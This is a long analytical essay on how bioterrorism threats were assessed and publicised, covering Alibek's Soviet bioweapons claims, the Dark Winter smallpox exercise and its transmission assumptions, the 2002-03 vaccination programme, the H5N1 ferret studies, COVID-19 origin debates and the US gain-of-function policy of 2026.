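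The cover of *Biohazard* introduces Alibek as the man who ran the Soviet biological weapons programme, although the prologue gives his post as first deputy chief of Biopreparat. Other writers also overstated his rank. Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* says he headed the Soviet programme, and Columbia University's *The demon in the freezer?* says he directed Biopreparat. The latter also credits the book with drawing much media attention to bioterrorism. His rank matters because the army had its own directorate for biological weapons, so although Alibek knew a great deal at first hand, he would not necessarily have known everything.

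### Which of Alibek's claims stood up

Other evidence strongly supports the core of his story. Pasechnik had independently described the same organisation. American officials later inspected the huge anthrax factory in Kazakhstan that Alibek had managed, and the United States paid to dismantle it. American scientists also found live anthrax spores in burial pits on the island where he said the army had tested its weapons.

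There is much less evidence for the size of the stockpile. Leitenberg writes that Alibek is the world's only source for the tonnage of anthrax, and that Alibek never put it above 200 tons. But in June 2005 Bill Frist, a surgeon and the Senate majority leader, said that the Soviet Union had stockpiled 5,000 tons a year of anthrax engineered to resist 16 antibiotics. According to Leitenberg, 5,000 tons was roughly what all the Soviet reserve factories could have made in a year if they had gone into production for a war. The stockpiled anthrax was an ordinary strain. Soviet scientists had developed a strain resistant to half as many antibiotics as Frist claimed, but had not stockpiled it.

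Historians dispute some of Alibek's other claims. He suspected that the Red Army had used tularemia, a bacterial disease, against German troops near Stalingrad in 1942. Alibek was born after the war, and later researchers have argued that wartime conditions are enough to explain the tularemia outbreak there.

Alibek's most famous claims concerned *chimeras*, microbes that combine genetic material from two or more others. He said that Soviet scientists had worked on combining smallpox with other dangerous viruses, which Russian officials denied. Alibek is not the only witness to such research. Sergei Popov, another Soviet weapons scientist who moved to the West, has described related attempts to make one microbe cause two diseases. But there is no public proof that anyone finished a chimera weapon, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that such Soviet work stayed exploratory. The Spectator's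 *Will any lone fanatic soon be capable of bioterrorism?* (2026) describes how this unfinished research reappears in Annie Jacobsen's *Biological War*.

The least convincing claim in *Biohazard* is its general one, that biological weapons are "cheap, easy to make, and easy to use." Alibek writes on the same page that Soviet scientists needed years to discover their lethal formulations, and they had state support. Leitenberg reports that Iran offered scientists at Vector, a leading Soviet virus institute, very generous pay in about 1994 but recruited none of them. He also found that al-Qaeda had not obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax by the time American forces overran its camps in late 2001. By 2005 Alibek himself was criticising an exercise for giving terrorists a form of smallpox that, he said, the Soviet programme had neither wanted nor been able to make.

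### David Willman's investigation

In July 2007 the *Los Angeles Times* published "Selling the Threat of Bioterrorism", its reporter David Willman's investigation of Alibek's influence and business interests. By Alibek's own count, he and the organisations that hired him had won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts. He had also put his name to pills sold on the internet that were supposed to strengthen the immune system. Willman reported that Alibek's most sensational research had failed peer review at two leading medical journals. In that work, Alibek and a colleague had suggested in 2003 that smallpox vaccine might give some protection against HIV. Willman also noted that no biological weapons had been found in Iraq, despite Alibek's warnings. Officials told Willman that they still valued Alibek's account of the Soviet programme.

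Alibek answered the charge of alarmism in *Biohazard*, long before Willman's article. He wrote that some people thought discussing the subject would cause needless fear, but that defences were dangerously inadequate and public ignorance would make an attack worse.

Alibek's financial interest in biodefence bears on some of his claims more than others, though it does not make any of them false. He told the debriefers about Biopreparat before he had a company, and other people could check much of what he said. His later forecasts about terrorists were harder to check, and he made them while his employers were seeking money for biodefence. When he argued for widespread smallpox vaccination in *Scientific American* in 2003, the magazine disclosed that he was vice-chairman of a firm that researched treatments against biological weapons.

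### Dark Winter step by step

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and officially only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, still hold the virus. Alibek's account of a Soviet smallpox weapon gave people reason to worry that others might have the virus too.

On 22 and 23 June 2001, a dozen former officials and other public figures met at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington to simulate a smallpox attack. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the organisers' account, credits the idea to John Hamre, who three years earlier had told Clinton that the plot of *The Cobra Event* was theoretically plausible. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University were among the exercise's main authors, with Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of the ANSER Institute for Homeland Security. An anti-terrorism institute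 in Oklahoma City paid for it.

Former senator Sam Nunn played the president. James Woolsey and William Sessions played the heads of the CIA and the FBI, the agencies they had once led, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Five journalists also took part, including Judith Miller of the *New York Times*, who was then finishing *Germs* with two colleagues.

The players received the story in three instalments. The script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), begins in December 2002 with a briefing on foreign affairs. Iraq is moving troops towards Kuwait and has reopened a suspect vaccine plant, where former Soviet weapons scientists are reportedly working. Russian police have arrested an associate of Osama bin Laden who was trying to buy Soviet pathogens. The president then learns of 20 confirmed smallpox cases in Oklahoma City and 30 suspected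 cases there and in two other states.

*Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) lists the assumptions behind the scenario, which the players did not know. The attackers had infected 3,000 people, each patient would infect ten more, 30% of patients would die, and the country had only 12 million doses of vaccine. Nunn's council decided to isolate patients, vaccinate the people around them and tell the public at once. It also sent another naval battle group to the Persian Gulf.

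Six days later there were 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 deaths. The council left decisions about isolation and the use of the National Guard to the states. By the thirteenth day there were 16,000 cases and at least 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine had run out. The exercise ended after the players were told to expect 17,000 more cases within 12 days and a tenfold increase with each generation of cases after that.

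The best-known figures come from that last briefing. According to the text reproduced in Hot Air's *A 'Dark Winter' of Ebola terrorism?* (2014), the epidemic "could conceivably" reach 3 million cases and a million deaths without large-scale and successful vaccination.

### Ten infections or three

The projection is simple to reconstruct. If each patient infects R others, the number of new cases after n generations is

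new cases = 3,000 × Rⁿ

The table compares the designers' assumption of ten with a rate of three, and lets the disease spread unchecked in both cases.

| | Ten infections per patient | Three infections per patient |
|---|---|---|
| People infected in the attack | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| New cases, generation 1 | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| New cases, generation 2 | 300,000 | 27,000 |
| New cases, generation 3 | 3,000,000 | 81,000 |
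| All cases | 3,333,000 | 120,000 |
| Deaths at 30% | about 1,000,000 | 36,000 |

With about two weeks between generations, as in the script, the third generation falls ill some six weeks after the first patients. By then the higher rate has produced 28 times as many cases and deaths as a rate of three. Even the lower rate would have caused the worst epidemic of its kind in modern American history, but it would have given the players a chance. Leitenberg objects that rates like the one in Dark Winter make disaster almost certain whatever the players do.

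The CDC published its own model a few months after the exercise. In *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) used a transmission rate of three, which they called "notably higher than most historical averages". They found that no other input affected the results more. With ten people initially infected and no countermeasures, they calculated 214 cases after 90 days at a rate of 1.5, and 4,478 at a rate of three.

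They also tested government responses. With 100 people infected at the start, officials could stop an outbreak within a year if they isolated a quarter of the remaining visibly ill patients each day and vaccination cut transmission by a third. About 4,200 people would fall ill. Health workers in past outbreaks had used a median of 2,155 vaccine doses per case, which implies about 9 million doses, fewer than the players in Dark Winter had. But Dark Winter began with 30 times as many infections, which at the same ratio would have required about 270 million doses. The shortage in the exercise therefore depended on the number of initial infections as well as the disputed rate of ten.

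Field experience also suggested a lower transmission rate. J. Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, told *Scientific American* that patients rarely infected more than two or three others. They became infectious only once they had symptoms, and by then most felt too ill to leave their beds. He called the assumption that nobody would effectively isolate the sick "totally unrealistic". In 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War, the median was two infections per case in the first generation, but the range was from none to 38.

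Dark Winter's designers had drawn on 34 European smallpox outbreaks between 1958 and 1973. They reasoned that only about 20% of Americans were still immune, since routine vaccination had ended in 1972, and that people now travelled more and lived closer together. They said a patient in Europe could have infected 10 to 20 others, so they considered ten infections per case a conservative assumption. A slide in the script made a stronger claim, that a single case had historically "infected 13 – 20 others", as if that were typical.

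This defence is partly sound, because the low historical averages come from places where many people were vaccinated and doctors isolated patients. They therefore understate how smallpox might spread in a country with neither protection. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* cites an estimate of 4.52 to 10.1 for spread without controls. Ten is near the top of that range and could be a reasonable worst case for a first wave that nobody has noticed. It is much harder to defend for three generations in a row, because hospitals would by then be looking for the disease.

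Barrett, an anthropologist, makes a different criticism, that the designers drew partly on numbers from Yugoslavia's 1972 epidemic but ignored the conditions that produced them. The epidemic began with one traveller and reached about 174 people. Most were Kosovo Albanians, a poor minority with few clinics, up to 30% of whom were unvaccinated. Even there the virus spread erratically, and the traveller infected none of the 37 people on his bus or the 21 in his household. In Barrett's view, the exercise drew attention to Iraq and emergency vaccine, when Yugoslavia's experience pointed to the importance of ordinary public health services.

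The organisers eventually lowered their assumed transmission rate. In spring 2004, a member of O'Toole's group, which had moved to the University of Pittsburgh, was still defending a rate of ten new infections per case. For Atlantic Storm, a sequel in January 2005, they used a rate of three in the first generation of transmission and 0.25 in the second. If the rate stayed at 0.25 in the third, Dark Winter's 3.3 million cases would fall to fewer than 15,000.

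### Could terrorists have done it?

Dark Winter's players had no reason to discuss how anybody had obtained the virus. Two years earlier, O'Toole (1999) had written in *Smallpox* that only terrorists with the resources of a rogue state could procure and use it. In the 2001 script, a briefer calls theft or diversion of the virus plausible and says whoever had it would face no major technical problems. This was a minority view among experts, at least for terrorists without state support. William Patrick, the former Army weapons developer who had advised Preston, thought only a state-sponsored group with a lot of money and connections could manage it.

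When critics raised the same objection to Atlantic Storm, O'Toole and Larsen cited BACUS, a once-secret Pentagon project of the late 1990s. O'Toole said that about four people, only one with any training in biology, had bought equipment online and made a harmless stand-in for anthrax. Leitenberg disputes nearly every part of this. Eight to ten people worked on the site, many with postgraduate degrees, and four or five experienced weapons specialists checked their work. The Pentagon wanted to learn whether such a site gives off detectable signs, so the organisers made sure the team succeeded. Nobody in the project worked with smallpox or any other virus.

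### How officials and the press used the exercise

A month after playing the president, Nunn told a House hearing that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency." The organisers' main findings supported him, and they did not depend on the assumption that each case would infect ten others. Hospitals had no spare capacity, federal and state officials disagreed about who was in charge, and nobody could make new vaccine quickly. A planner looking for such weaknesses has good reason to choose a severe case.

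Problems arose when people treated the Dark Winter scenario as a forecast. *Scientific American* reported that Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had referred to the exercise several times, and the magazine wrote that the scenario "predicts" up to a million deaths. The Vindicator's *Dark Winter*, a December 2001 newspaper summary, called it a federal simulation run by federal officials, although private organisations had staged it, mostly with former officials. In a magazine article, Dave Duffy wrote that a million Americans were dead within seven weeks. The exercise had stopped on its thirteenth day with about a thousand deaths, and the million was a conditional projection.

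Some of the press questioned the numbers. In autumn 2001, soon after Frist had said that smallpox could kill 40 million Americans, Steven Milloy's Fox News commentary *smallpox attack exaggerated* used the CDC study to attack the rate of ten. Milloy thought the danger was overstated, but he supported the government's order for 40 million doses of vaccine.

### The vaccination programme of 2002 and 2003

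On 13 December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate Americans against smallpox, which no longer existed in nature. About half a million military personnel would have to take the vaccine. Roughly the same number of health workers would be asked to volunteer, and later phases would bring the total to about 10.5 million. Bush took the vaccine himself and said the government knew of no imminent attack.

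The vaccine contained a live virus, related to smallpox but much milder, which could harm people with weak immune systems and spread to patients and relatives. Past experience suggested one or two deaths per million people vaccinated for the first time. At that rate, vaccinating 10.5 million people would cause up to about 20 deaths, or fewer if many had been vaccinated as children.

Whether vaccinating in advance was worth it depended heavily on the disputed transmission rate. Suppose it would prevent one in ten of the deaths in a Dark Winter attack. If each patient infected ten others, it would save 100,000 lives in an attack, and the programme could be expected to save more people than it killed if the chance of an attack were above 0.02%. If each patient infected three others, it would save 3,600, and the chance would have to be above about 0.6%. Vaccination also protects many people when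 given up to about four days after exposure, which weakens the case for vaccinating in advance.

Lane wanted to vaccinate only about 40,000 first responders beforehand. The Heritage Foundation's *Public Health and National Security Planning* argued that everybody should be offered the vaccine because even a local attack could kill a million or more people. Many Americans seemed to want it. Henry Miller, in *A Smallpox Shot in the Dark*, cited a poll in which 60% said they would choose vaccination.

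Health workers were much less willing to be vaccinated. The civilian programme had largely stopped by June 2003. It had vaccinated 38,257 people, less than 8% of the half million intended and close to the number Lane had recommended. Several hospitals refused to take part because they feared for their patients or doubted that an attack was likely. The CDC reported more than 50 heart complications. Three recently vaccinated people died of heart attacks that spring, and although nobody proved that the vaccine had caused them, the deaths discouraged other volunteers. Congress did not provide compensation for injuries until April, months after vaccinations had begun. The military programme continued, since soldiers had little choice. CBS News reported that its side effects included rashes, a couple of cases of brain inflammation and a heart infection.

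In August 2003 a panel of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, opposed offering the vaccine to the general public. Its chairman, Brian Strom, said in HealthDay's *Panel* (2003) that doing so "did not meet the standards of medical ethics". He also told reporters, according to PBS (2003), that smallpox was not the only threat to public health and that vaccination was not the only way to prepare for it. The panel's final review was the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005). According to the headline of Relias Media's *IOM*, a trade report on the review, the CDC had never made a case for the vaccine. People had to accept a known risk from the vaccine, but officials gave them no estimate of the danger from smallpox.

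### The anthrax letters and Iraq

The Dark Winter exercise took place just over eleven weeks before September 11, 2001, and the first anthrax case became public three weeks after that date. *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2002) describes how the anthrax letters, which killed five people, turned bioterrorism from a subject for narrow policy circles into constant news. *Germs* came out in the same weeks and became a bestseller. Miller herself opened an envelope of white powder at the *New York Times*, though the powder proved harmless. Readers bought the book because of the anthrax letters, so its sales are weak evidence that it created the alarm.

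By Leitenberg's figures, US biodefence spending rose from $414 million in fiscal year 2001 to an estimated $7.5 billion in 2005. The anthrax letters explain this increase better than any book or exercise does, but they don't explain the focus on smallpox. Anthrax does not pass from person to person, and a policy based only on the letters would have concentrated on antibiotics and anthrax vaccine.

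Dark Winter may help to explain the turn to smallpox. Barrett writes that briefings for the vice-president and the national security adviser brought support for a national vaccination campaign, but his only source is SourceWatch, a collaborative website. Smallpox was also a priority before the exercise. It was on Clinton's stockpile list in 1998, and the CDC had already ordered 40 million doses, due from 2004, according to the exercise's script. After the letters, the government sped up that order and bought enough vaccine for every American. Dark Winter could have made officials keener to buy vaccine, but they had begun doing so before the exercise.

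The approach of war with Iraq best fits the timing of the vaccination programme. In June 2002 the CDC's advisory committee had recommended vaccinating perhaps 20,000 people. By December, three months before the invasion, the White House wanted to vaccinate millions. Its fears had some basis, since Iraq had admitted in 1995 to an earlier biological weapons programme, but the evidence that Iraq held smallpox was weak. In November the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence believed Iraq probably had secret stocks of the virus. On 3 December, ten days before Bush's announcement, Miller reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA was investigating an informant's claim that a Russian scientist had given Iraq a dangerous strain. Both papers were reporting suspicions that officials already held, so the articles more likely spread the fear than started it.

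Other reports tied Iraq to the anthrax letters or to new weapons. In October 2001, ABC News reported that the anthrax contained an additive typical of Iraq's programme, but further tests did not confirm this. In February 2003, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile germ factories. He relied heavily on an Iraqi informant known as Curveball, who later admitted that he had made the story up. In May, Miller and Broad reported that American analysts had linked two captured trailers to germ weapons, and the following month they reported that other analysts disagreed. The CIA's Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The group also found no evidence that Iraq had kept or acquired smallpox.

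Pasechnik and Alibek had been right about a secret programme when many experts doubted it, and their example may have made later informants easier to believe. But inspectors had seen the Soviet sites and found much of what the defectors described, whereas United Nations inspectors in Iraq had found no active biological weapons programme before the invasion. In May 2004 *New York Times* editors told readers that some of the paper's coverage of Iraqi weapons had been less rigorous than it should have been, and that it had relied too readily on Iraqi exiles who wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown.

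## From the 2011 bird flu experiments to the COVID-19 origins debate: coverage of gain-of-function research

The biodefence budget that grew after the anthrax letters also paid for research on natural diseases, including influenza. In 2011, two flu projects that received money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) raised public fears about a new kind of engineered pathogen, made openly by scientists who were working for public health and wanted to publish.

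### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but by 2011 it had killed nearly 60% of patients with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could start to spread among mammals. Each produced an altered virus that passed through the air between ferrets, the animals that flu researchers usually study in place of people. The results suggested that an H5N1 pandemic could begin in nature, which some virologists had doubted.

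Fouchier described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any journal had published it. *New Scientist* reported it that month, to little effect. Wider alarm began in November, when *Science* reported that government advisers were examining both manuscripts. Fouchier told the magazine that his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Paul Keim, an anthrax specialist who chaired the advisers, said he could not think of a scarier organism and that anthrax was not scary at all by comparison. In January 2012 the *New York Times* ran an editorial headlined "An Engineered Doomsday". It argued that the research should never have been done and called for the Dutch virus to be destroyed unless scientists found better reasons to keep it.

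The most frightening descriptions came from scientists, and reporters passed them on. Many articles then combined the spread between ferrets with the 60% death rate among human patients, as if Fouchier's virus had both properties. In February 2012 Fouchier told a meeting in Washington that it spread less well than seasonal flu, although *New Scientist* had reported the opposite from Malta. None of the ferrets that caught it through the air had died, and the only deaths were among animals that researchers had directly given a very large dose. Kawaoka's virus had killed no ferrets.

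The human death rate was also uncertain, because doctors mostly tested people who were already very ill and virologists disagreed about how many mild cases there were. If doctors had missed nine mild infections for every case they confirmed, the true rate would have been about 6%, which is still at least twice the usual estimate for the 1918 pandemic.

### Two opposite recommendations

The advisers belonged to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US government set up after the anthrax letters. The board could only make recommendations. In December 2011 it advised both journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods, something it had never done before. The following month, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments.

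At the end of March 2012 the board reversed itself. It unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for a revised version of Fouchier's. The researchers had clarified their results, and some members now thought the details would help countries monitor bird flu. Officials had also found no workable way to share the methods only with scientists who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a dissenting member, complained that the organisers had planned the meeting to get that result. Both papers were out by the end of June.

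The researchers extended their halt to a year while the government wrote rules. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that two policy documents followed in February 2013, a month after work had resumed. Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute funded much of the research, wrote in a 2012 article that its benefits outweighed its risks, a line that The Spectator found quoted in Annie Jacobsen's *Biological War*. Fauci also argued in the 2012 article for keeping the halt until scientists and governments had settled how to decide which experiments were justified.

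### The 2014 funding pause

In the summer of 2014 the CDC revealed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and that one of its laboratories had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Around the same time, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but in October the Obama administration paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials had learned from the ferret studies which research to worry about, but the timing of the pause suggests that the accidents prompted it more than the press coverage of 2011 did.

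Scientists who tried to calculate the danger reached very different answers. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who co-wrote Dark Winter, used past infections among workers in American high-security laboratories to estimate a chance of about 0.2% per laboratory per year that somebody would catch the virus. They put the chance that one such infection would spread widely at 5% to 60%. Multiplying these figures gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that a laboratory does such work. Using a range of possible death tolls, they calculated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

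Fouchier replied that his laboratory had stronger protections than the laboratories in their data, including vaccinated staff, and that his virus was less dangerous than they assumed. He estimated that it would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. A risk that low depends on every safeguard working as designed and on their failures being independent of each other. The accidents of 2014, in which trained people at leading institutions ignored or misunderstood procedures, are a good reason to doubt his estimate, though they don't show that the higher one is right.

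Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new review system. Over the next few years officials sent only a handful of projects through it, and they kept the reviewers' names secret.

### Early dismissal of a laboratory origin

COVID-19 appeared in late 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city that had both a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and a market that sold live wild animals. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who had organised the statement, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan institute. The journal did not publish a fuller account of his interests until June 2021.

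"The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020, had more influence. Kristian Andersen and four other scientists argued from the virus's genome that nobody had deliberately constructed it, and said they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible. Messages that a House committee published in 2023 showed that Andersen had privately thought an accidental escape very likely in early February 2020. The five scientists say that further evidence changed their minds. They were entitled to change them, but the public could not have known how recently they had held the opposite view.

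Newspapers often treated the question of the virus's origin as closed. When Senator Tom Cotton suggested in February 2020 that the virus might be linked to a laboratory in Wuhan, the *Washington Post* reported that he was repeating a conspiracy theory that experts had already debunked. The experts it quoted had mostly rejected a different claim, that the virus was a biological weapon. Fifteen months later the paper corrected the article, removing both "conspiracy theory" and "debunked". In February 2021 Facebook began deleting posts that claimed the virus was man-made, and it stopped that May.

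There were reasons for this hostility. President Trump said in April 2020 that he had seen evidence for a laboratory origin but would not describe it. Some of his supporters were spreading claims that the virus was a Chinese weapon, and Asian Americans were being harassed. But the political motives of some people who hold a view don't determine whether it is true, and reporters had no evidence that could rule out an accident.

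### The essays and books of 2021

The novelist Nicholson Baker argued for a laboratory origin in *New York* magazine in January 2021. In March a joint study team from the World Health Organization (WHO) and China called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely", but the WHO's director-general said the possibility needed more investigation. In May Nicholas Wade, a former science reporter at the *New York Times*, published a long essay online and in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, arguing that the evidence favoured an engineered virus that had escaped by accident. He relied heavily on a feature that helps the virus enter human cells. Its closest known relatives lacked this feature, but similar ones occur naturally in more distant coronaviruses. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore told Wade that the feature was a "smoking gun", then said after publication that he should have chosen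 softer words.

Nine days after the *Bulletin* published Wade's essay, 18 scientists, including Lipsitch and the molecular biologist Alina Chan, wrote in *Science* that accidental release and natural spillover both remained viable explanations. On 26 May President Biden told the intelligence agencies to report on the pandemic's origins within 90 days. The essay helped make the subject respectable among journalists, but it cannot have started the government's inquiry, because Biden had already asked the agencies for a report in March.

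*Viral*, a book by Chan and the British science writer Matt Ridley, followed in November. It collected the circumstantial evidence about the Wuhan institute and gave the case for each origin, without claiming to have proved either. By then internet researchers had also published a 2018 grant proposal, with EcoHealth and the institute as partners, to alter bat coronaviruses in ways that reminded critics of the feature Wade had written about. A Pentagon agency had turned the proposal down, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead.

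### Four claims about the origin

"Lab leak" can mean that a researcher caught an unaltered virus from a sample, or that a virus modified in a laboratory escaped. Both differ from the claim that a state made the virus as a weapon to harm people. The table compares these claims with natural spillover, in which an animal infects people outside any laboratory, and gives the conclusions of the US intelligence agencies and the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens.

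| Claim | US intelligence agencies | WHO advisory group, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural spillover | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured it with low confidence in 2021, and still favoured it in January 2025 | Best supported by the available evidence, but unproven |
| Accidental release of a natural virus | The FBI (moderate confidence, 2021), the Energy Department (low, 2023) and the CIA (low, 2025) favoured a laboratory incident, which could fit this claim or the next | Could not investigate it or rule it out, because China had withheld information |
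| Accidental release of a modified virus | Most agencies thought genetic engineering unlikely, with low confidence, in 2021; almost all rejected it in 2023 | Found no scientific evidence to support it |
| Deliberate weapon | All agencies rejected it in 2023, after broad agreement in 2021 | Not among the explanations it assessed |

Low confidence means that the information is thin or open to several readings, so the agencies disagreed on a question that none of them had much evidence about. The January 2025 count comes from a memo described in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that obtained the memo through a lawsuit. According to the memo, both hypotheses remained plausible, and two unnamed agencies had recently changed their confidence in some judgements. The press widely covered the CIA's change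 of position as support for a laboratory leak, but news reports at the time said that it was not based on new intelligence.

The WHO group was also divided. One member resigned shortly before the report came out, and three others asked for their names to be taken off it.

Supporters of a laboratory origin have a strong geographical argument. The bats that carry the virus's closest known relatives live more than a thousand kilometres from Wuhan, yet the outbreak began in the city where scientists collected and studied such viruses. China has also refused to share important records, and after years of searching nobody has found an infected animal that could have started the pandemic. Newly declassified records add a little to this case. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* reports that government scientists concluded in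 May 2020 that the institute had the viruses, methods and research needed for a modified virus to escape, though they did not conclude that one had escaped.

The case for natural spillover starts with the market. Many of the earliest known patients had worked there or lived nearby, and swabs from its stalls contained the virus alongside genetic material from animals that can catch it. The earlier SARS epidemic began with the wildlife trade. No one has shown that the institute had a virus close enough to be the ancestor of the pandemic one. No infected animal has been found, but this is limited evidence against spillover because the authorities closed and cleaned the market before anyone had tested the live mammals on sale.

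An invented example shows how the two coincidences weigh against each other. Suppose a natural outbreak was equally likely to begin in any of 20 cities, including Wuhan, but a leak from the institute would have begun in Wuhan. The location then multiplies the odds of a leak by 20. Now suppose an outbreak from the institute had only a 1 in 20 chance of first showing up around a wildlife market, while a natural one was nearly certain to. That divides the odds by 20, so the two clues cancel out. Much of the real argument is about the second number. If doctors found market cases mainly because they were looking for links to the market, the cluster is weaker evidence than it appears.

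Coverage still moves from one claim to another without distinguishing them. *The Threat That Could End Modern Civilization in Less Than a Week* (Amanpour and Company, August 2026), for example, introduced an interview with Jacobsen by moving directly from the renewed debate about COVID-19 to biological weapons, a connection that every US intelligence agency had rejected.

### What the public believed

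Some Americans suspected a laboratory origin before Wade published his essay. In a Pew Research Center survey in March 2020, 43% thought the virus had most likely come about naturally and 29% thought somebody had developed it in a laboratory. Most of the second group, 23% of all respondents, thought it had been developed deliberately.

In a *Politico*–Harvard poll in summer 2021, 52% of respondents said the virus had leaked from a laboratory and 28% said it came from an infected animal. In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2023, just after news of the Energy Department's change of position, 64% favoured a leak and 22% natural transmission. Pew had asked about a virus made in a laboratory, while the later polls asked about a leak, so the figures cannot show exactly how far opinion moved. They show that a majority came to favour an explanation that still divided the intelligence agencies, and that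 experts' early dismissal of it had not persuaded many people for long.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The pandemic also changed what regulators considered dangerous. US rules had focused on pathogens that kill a large share of their victims. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that in 2022 the board that had reviewed the ferret papers proposed widening the rules, because COVID-19 had shown how much damage a very contagious disease could do even with a low death rate. Lipsitch told the reporters that the draft made important advances but left a lot unaddressed. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that he gave the final version an A minus and regretted that the public would not see detailed information about risky projects.

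That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to replace it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern, and suspended it elsewhere until new rules were ready. It also called for new rules on synthesis screening. The White House's fact sheet named the Wuhan institute as an example of what the order would prevent, which is unusually direct evidence that the origins debate shaped a policy. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported cautious support from Lipsitch, while other experts feared that vague wording would stop useful, low-risk studies.

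The replacement policy was due in about four months but took more than fourteen. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible, able to infect new hosts or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Second, it must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". If a project might meet the definition, an independent body has to review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists who fail to recognise and report a dangerous result can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

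The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus, whereas the new policy covers any microbe or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or materials. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments would very probably fall under the ban. Other cases are much harder to judge. A biologist who studies how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a drug may produce one of the seven outcomes, so the decision would depend on the second condition. The policy's examples of serious consequences include a surge in hospital admissions, trade losses and the release of an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits.

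This explains how Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for over a decade, could say, as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy might turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". A longer article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects have been suspended since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In it, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, accuses the government of trying to chill all research on infectious disease.

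The American Society for Microbiology made the main practical objection. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should pay for safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting work that helps to detect and treat disease. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented the policy as the first explicit ban on research that could endanger American lives.

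The best argument for the policy holds however COVID-19 began. Laboratory accidents happen, a very transmissible virus needs to escape only once, and the people who would die have no say in the experiment. Scientists and the agencies that fund them also have an interest in approving their own projects, so outside review makes sense. A rule based on outcomes can cover a pathogen that nobody thought to put on a list. But that breadth also creates the uncertainty Lipsitch complains of, and a scientist facing a five-year penalty has good reason to avoid harmless work that resembles banned work.

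The ban also applies only to federally funded research. Restricting privately funded research would require further action, including new laws. Purely computational work remains legal unless it involves a country or institution of concern, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes. That limit matters more as software gets better at designing biological material.

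### The Senate hearing of July 2026

By the time the policy came out, the administration had declared the origins question settled. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", accuses Fauci of prompting the "Proximal Origin" paper to promote a natural explanation. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing director of national intelligence, released 67 documents under the ODNI headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. She accused Fauci of manipulating intelligence assessments and lying to Congress.

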